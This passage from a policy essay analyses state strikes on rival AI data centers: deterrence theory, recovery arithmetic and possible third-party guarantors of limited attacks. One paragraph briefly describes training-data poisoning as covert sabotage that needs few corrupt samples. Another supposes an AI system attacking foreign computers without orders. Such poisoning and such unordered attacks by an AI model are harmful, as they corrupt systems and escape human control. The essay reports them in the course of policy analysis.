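The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang made the best-known argument about such attacks in 2025. They expect great powers to fear a rival that alone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, and so to sabotage any rival that races to build it first. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the methods they foresee as cyberattacks on data centers, or even strikes on the chips and power supplies used for training. If deterrence worked as the three hope, the fear of sabotage would stop states from racing. But a government has reason to slow its program only if it expects its rivals to leave the slower program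 alone.

Peter Wildeford, who writes on AI policy, objected in 2025 that nobody had drawn a clear red line for an attack. An essay in the magazine AI Frontiers that year questioned whether governments could observe a rival's progress well enough to know when it had crossed one. Both objections also apply to a promise to stop striking. If the striking state can't say what level of AI justified the first attack, no outsider can say whether the target has reached a level that would justify another.

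CNAS recognized part of this problem in its August 2026 report, noting that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might not arrive at a single visible moment. It recommended tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. Its only recommendation on intervention was a rehearsal. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage on how a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack.

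The report's author, Jacob Stokes, discussed strikes at an online event in early September. According to 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), Stokes said American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need before deciding on extreme measures. The measures discussed included bombing Chinese data centers that train and run AGI. Stokes acknowledged that such bombing could draw the two countries into a full-scale war.

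Hu Xijin (2026), a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, replied on the news site ifeng that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war. He proposed hitting American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and targets in the United States itself, using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. Hu was writing as a private commentator and said the purpose was to prevent a war, so the article is weak evidence of what Beijing would do. A government might also sound just as fierce in public while planning a smaller response.

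Hu's proposal shows that China would have to make a believable promise too. American commanders could not be sure from a missile's flight whether it carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead. A third party that wanted to keep the exchange limited would have to reassure both governments within minutes.

### What a strike would buy

In Kuwait, both sides could see when the last Iraqi soldier had left. A delay to an AI program is harder to verify because it is the gap between when the program reaches some level of ability and when it would have reached it without the strikes. Both dates are still estimates when the bombing stops.

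A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a state's compute, meaning the chips that train and run its AI systems and the data centers that house them, doubles every nine months. (Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter was growing at about that rate.) If an attack destroys a fraction $f$ of the compute and the rest keeps doubling at the same rate, the state regains its former total after

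$$t = 9\log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right) \text{ months}.$$

Destroying half therefore buys nine months, and destroying 90 percent buys about thirty.

These figures assume that the state's remaining stock of chips grows at its old percentage rate, that algorithms don't improve, and that the state divides its surviving chips among projects as before. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows how long the leading project would need to regain the ability it had just before the attack.

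| Assumption | Half destroyed | 90 percent destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving compute doubles every nine months | 9 months | 30 months |
| Better algorithms also halve the compute needed every nine months | 4.5 months | 15 months |
| The government raises the leading project's share of compute from 25 to 80 percent | No delay | 15 months |
| Chip suppliers deliver as many chips as they had planned before the attack | 5 months | 8 months |

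In the third row, an attack that destroys half the country's compute leaves the leading project with more compute than it had before. It had 25 percent of the original total and now has 80 percent of the remaining half, which is 40 percent of the original total.

The last row shows the case in which a striking state has the clearest reason to break its promise. If factories keep delivering chips on schedule, destroying data centers delays the program by less than a year. The striking state would be tempted to bomb the factories as well, or to return every few months. It might have intended a single night of strikes and discovered only afterwards how little time it had gained.

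Even in the first row, the motive to strike returns once the target has recovered. If an American attack in December 2026 delayed the program by thirty months, the promise would be hardest to keep in mid-2029, when a different president would be in office. A guarantor would therefore have to remain in place after the bombing had ended and the government that ordered it had left office.

#### Falling behind without another bomb

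The target would also lose ground to the striking state. Suppose the two start with equal compute, and both double it every nine months. After an attack that destroys 90 percent of the target's compute, the striking state has ten times as much. Thirty months later the target has recovered its old total, but the striking state still has ten times as much as the target.

The strikes have delayed the target's program by thirty months without delaying its rival's. The target will remain in a worse position relative to its rival unless it grows faster or the rival slows down. A guarantee against renewed bombing would not make up for this loss, just as a promise not to invade would not have addressed Finland's fear of further Soviet demands in 1939.

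Unlike Libya and Iraq, China would have nuclear weapons to protect it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Fearon argues that AGI would not enable a state to conquer a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons. If so, China's own arsenal makes a promise not to overthrow its government more believable than any outsider could. China's remaining fears would be another attack on its AI program and a growing American lead.

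The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe AGI can do, whether or not they are right. A government that expected a rival's AI to neutralize its nuclear weapons would feel little safer for having them. Mueller also notes that a state that already has AGI might attack others to preserve its advantage. Winning the race therefore wouldn't necessarily remove the motive to strike.

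#### Targets that serve a wider war

Data centers also make ambiguous targets. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* warns that much of a country's economy might come to depend on a few dozen very large sites. A state planning a general war would have good reason to hit them first. So Beijing could learn little from the choice of targets about whether Washington intended to stop, just as Tehran learned little about American aims from attacks on Iranian missile depots.

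The attacker could also stop bombing and continue sabotaging the program in secret. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes research on poisoning, in which an attacker slips corrupt samples into a model's training data. The number of samples needed is almost the same for large and small training sets, so poisoning could take little effort. An engineer whose model failed might not know whether an enemy or a mistake was responsible, so a guarantor could not confidently penalize a breach.

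### What might reassure the target

Mueller groups the ways a state could discourage attacks on its AI program into defense, threats of retaliation, and reassurance combined with rewards. The third group includes joint research, greater openness about AI projects, and even leaving the state's own AI infrastructure vulnerable to attack. Mueller doubts that reassurance would work well between Washington and Beijing now, because reputations change slowly and each side will notice whatever confirms its suspicions.

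Two of Mueller's points help in designing a guarantee. Being vulnerable to a rival reassures it only if it could do enough damage to deter misconduct. Rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well, because a reward given all at once leaves nothing to withhold. Citing Pauly, Mueller also warns that promised rewards have credibility problems of their own.

A target can also reduce its need for a guarantor. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks. A resilient target loses less if it trusts a promise to stop and the promise is broken. But if its program survives the first night of strikes almost intact, the striking state hasn't obtained its delay and has more reason to continue.

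### Testing the candidates

A third party would need information and independence to vouch for a promise that strikes will only delay an AI program, and it would need leverage that lasts for years to enforce that promise. The ratings below are inferences from how similar third parties behaved in earlier conflicts.

| Candidate | Information | Independence | Leverage | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
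| Security Council, if the United States and China fight each other | Little | None | None | None |
| Security Council, if the target is weaker | Good if rivals vote freely | Fair | Legal limits and loss of partners | Good only with an end date |
| Allies with bases | Good | Low | Greater over a long campaign than a raid | Weeks |
| Makers of chips and chip-making equipment | Some | Low | Strong over the target's recovery | Years, if they resist pressure |
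| Switzerland, Singapore or Oman | Mostly what each side tells them | Fair to good | Very little | Good as messengers |
| Gulf states that host compute | Some | Low | Some | Weak |
| Technical inspectorate | Good on chips, poor on aims | Depends on its staff and funding | None alone | Good while both sides consent |

#### The Security Council

If the United States and China fought each other, each could veto any resolution against it, and the General Assembly could bind neither.

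The Council could do more if the target were a weaker state with no nuclear weapons and no friend among the permanent members. If such a state were building an AI system that both Washington and Beijing considered dangerous, the Council could authorize strikes on named sites for five days and require a new vote for any further attack. A Chinese vote for an American-led operation would be fairly good evidence that its aims were limited, because China would have reason to oppose a wider American war.

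If the two powers agreed, that would also frighten the target, which would have nobody left to defend it. And if all the major powers agreed, they could probably stop selling chips to the target instead of bombing it. A state that imports its chips can't return to its earlier growth trend without sellers, so its attackers would have less reason to strike again. Their promise to stop would be easier to believe, but the target would have lost its program for much longer than the word "delay" suggests.

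#### Allies with bases

American allies in Asia could not reliably prevent a first strike on China, because bombers flying from the United States and missiles launched from submarines don't need allied airfields. The allies would have more control over a campaign lasting weeks, which would need tanker aircraft, repairs and rescue crews nearby. That control would help support a promise of limited force, because the target most needs protection against the later attacks. Saudi Arabia had the same kind of power over the American escort mission in May 2026.

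Mueller suggests that an AI partnership might somewhat reassure China even if it excluded China, provided China expected America's allies to moderate American behavior. Hu's plan would put that moderation at risk. A host government might refuse access to its bases to avoid Chinese missile attacks, but if China attacked anyway, the government might expand access, as Britain and Saudi Arabia did after Iranian attacks.

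#### Makers of chips and chip-making equipment

Companies in the Netherlands and Japan make equipment for producing advanced chips, and companies in Taiwan and South Korea make many of the chips and memory components. These countries' governments can't stop a strike, but they can influence how quickly the target recovers. If the striking state broke its promise to stop at delay, they could penalize it by helping the target rebuild sooner, which would shorten the delay it wanted.

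Suppose the suppliers restrict sales to the target, so that its compute doubles only every eighteen months. They announce that they will lift the restrictions if anyone attacks it again, which would restore a nine-month doubling time. The striking state then considers a second attack that would destroy half the target's compute. Measured against the target's compute on the eve of that attack, the two paths after $t$ months are

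$$\text{no attack: } 2^{t/18}, \qquad \text{attack: } \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2^{t/9}.$$

After eighteen months, the target would have as much compute as if it had never been attacked, and from then on it would have more. A government that cared about the next three years should therefore not attack. If the attack destroyed 90 percent of the compute, however, catching up would take sixty months, so the same threat would do much less to deter a massive strike.

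The suppliers might not carry out the threat, so Beijing should probably not rely on such a promise, even though the penalty fits the breach well. They would have to equip China against American wishes, just after the United States had shown how dangerous it considered Chinese AI. Most of them depend on American protection, and Taiwan fears a Chinese attack.

The suppliers' power may also be declining. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, note that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek kept producing competitive models despite American restrictions on advanced chips. They doubt that any single government can control AI by controlling its supplies.

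#### Neutral states

Switzerland was useful as a messenger in 2020 because the United States and Iran had no embassies in each other's capitals. The United States and China have embassies and can telephone each other, so a neutral messenger would add less unless the attack had cut communications or the two governments had stopped answering.

Singapore has close ties with both powers and would suffer badly from a war between them. By the logic of Kydd's models, that vulnerability makes it less credible, because a mediator that dreads war is tempted to vouch for a promise it doubts. Switzerland is farther away and might be easier to believe. Oman has experience as a mediator, but Israel and the United States attacked Iran twice while Oman was arranging talks. Oman also has no evident way to learn what American planners intend for Chinese data centers.

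Any of the three could host inspectors or hold money. Each would still need to decide how to respond if a much larger power demanded the money back, as Washington did with the Iranian funds in Qatar.

#### Gulf states that host compute

Some of America's compute is in countries that might seem able to hold it as security for a promise. Defense.info reports that Washington allowed chip sales to the Saudi company HUMAIN and the Emirati company G42, partly to tie the region to American rather than Chinese AI. In principle, a host government could promise to switch off American-owned systems on its territory if the United States resumed an attack on China.

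The war with Iran exposed a weakness in this idea. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Amazon confirmed structural damage, power cuts and water damage from fire-suppression systems. Iran's state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Help Net Security instead attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a drone that had been shot down.

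Whichever account is right, the attacks made the Gulf states more dependent on American air defenses to protect their data centers. They also need American permission to buy the chips. A government in that position would probably not switch off American computers during a war with China, and if it did, Washington could stop the next shipment of chips.

The attacks also show that having civilian customers may do little to protect a data center. Banks and shops that relied on the Amazon sites lost service because an attacker could also describe the sites as military. China could say the same of American data centers in the Gulf, and the United States could say it of data centers in China. A guarantor that promised to penalize attacks on civilian sites would soon have to decide which sites were civilian.

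#### A technical inspectorate

Inspectors might reduce the striking state's reason to attack again. If they could certify that the target had only a tenth of its former compute, the striking state would know it had achieved the delay it wanted and might worry less about rumors of a secret site. But inspectors couldn't tell the target what the striking state's leaders would decide two years later.

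Vaynman and Volpe doubt that governments could create an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. States accepted nuclear inspection partly because a visit to a power plant reveals little about their tanks, ships or other industries. Military and civilian AI often use the same systems, so inspectors would have to examine algorithms, training data and how a state uses its models. That could expose military weaknesses and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of shared systems and revealing inspections a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military AI easier to recognize.

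Their argument is strongest against an agreement about what AI may be used for. A guarantee of delay might require only counting chips and measuring power use, which reveals less than inspecting how the AI is used. Brookings notes that large sites are expensive to hide, which also helps. But a chip count misses improvements in algorithms, which could halve a thirty-month delay while the count stayed exactly on trend, as the second row of the recovery table shows.

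A count also can't prove that there are no undeclared chips. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when Washington wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow offered three. That summer they banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. Governments might similarly manage to limit only very large data centers.

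### What the two powers have set up so far

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks directly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping raised the subject in Beijing in May 2026 and asked their officials to set up a channel. 愛傳媒 cites a Reuters report that the first formal talks on AI safety would take place in mid-September and cover dangers such as cyberattacks by AI systems. After the two leaders met again in September, Axios reported that Washington had announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

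The incident channel could be valuable in the first hours of a crisis. If an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other without orders, its government could say so before the other government responded. A state could also use the channel to say that its strike was over, but no outsider would be there to check that claim.

Trump and Xi talked about AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI under human control. According to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included that agreement. A third party would struggle to guarantee a commitment that the two governments haven't written down.

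Britain has offered a wider forum, the G20 group of major economies. On November 30 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The proposal covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. An inspectorate could build on the independent checks, but China would probably want other governments to share control of it because Britain is a close American ally.

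CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that AI safety belongs on the agenda of high-level talks with the United States because some AI risks cross borders and no country can manage them alone. A shared fear of accidents is a narrower basis for cooperation than trust. It might be enough for an agreement to report incidents, but the published accounts of these talks don't describe any promise by the two countries not to attack each other's data centers.

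### The best case for a partial guarantee

No candidate passes all four tests, but some of them could cover one another's weaknesses. The following arrangement is hypothetical, and no government has proposed it. After a strike, the two states would agree to four measures:

1. The striking state would freeze its own compute until the target had regained its former total.
2. Inspectors from several countries would count chips and measure power use at large sites in both states.
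3. The striking state would place some of its chips in a third country, which would disable them if the attacks resumed.
4. The freeze and the inspections would expire on a fixed date unless both states renewed them.

The freeze is the most important part. If both states began with equal compute and the attack destroyed half the target's, nine months of recovery under the freeze would make them equal again, so the attack would have delayed the target without leaving it permanently behind. A striking state that wanted time to make AI safer or to negotiate might accept this, but one that wanted to win the race would refuse, because it would lose the lead it had just gained. The striking state's decision on the freeze would therefore give the target better evidence of the striker's aims than an ally's praise or a mediator's assurance.

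The inspectors would watch the striking state as well as the target. They would report only quantities, which would avoid some of the intrusion that worries Vaynman and Volpe. They could also tell the striking state when the target was approaching the agreed total, so that the target's recovery would not surprise it.

The chips held abroad would work like the Algerian escrow of 1981, except that the striking state would have to leave its own property at risk. By the recovery formula, forfeiting a tenth of its compute would lose it only about six weeks of growth, which would hardly deter an attack expected to set the target back by nine months. It would have to forfeit half to lose nine months itself. If it thought the host had only an even chance of disabling the chips, it would need to have three-quarters of its compute at risk for the expected loss to reach nine months.

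No major power is likely to place half its AI industry under another government's control, so the escrow could deter only small breaches, such as a raid on one rebuilt site. The condition on penalties is the same as for any guarantor, with the gain and the loss both measured in months.

The expiry date would make the freeze easier to accept, and it should fall before the target fully recovers. If recovery takes thirty months, a twenty-four-month agreement leaves six months to negotiate a renewal while the striking state still has the time it wanted. But the final months would be the weakest, like the last steps in Qatar's seven-day plan for Iran, because each side would have little left to lose by breaking the agreement.

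#### Why agree only after a strike?

If two governments are willing to accept inspections and a freeze after an attack, they could accept them beforehand and make the attack unnecessary. A more convincing guarantee therefore makes it harder to explain why the striking state needed to attack.

A government may refuse limits on its AI program until it has seen that its rival is willing to use force. Iraq accepted weapons inspections in 1991 only after losing a war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the war had wrecked its army. A government that could still destroy American cities would be under much less pressure to accept limits. It would also have a new reason to keep inspectors out, since an attacker could use their list of surviving data centers to choose its next targets.

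Some American critics would reject the freeze even in peacetime. NIPP (2026), a think tank, argues against AI arms control with China, partly because it doubts that China would comply. It contends that Beijing benefits from foreign markets where governments enforce treaties as law, while protecting its own market. If Washington believed this, it would expect to be the only side that honored the freeze. Beijing could reply by pointing to the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement.

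The objection matters much less when the target is a weaker state that depends on imported chips. Suppliers could control its recovery, the Security Council could set an end date, and the target might have to admit inspectors even if it distrusted them. A partial guarantee between the United States and China would have a better chance if the two governments negotiated it before any attack, because neither would then have to reveal where its surviving chips were to a state that had just bombed the others.
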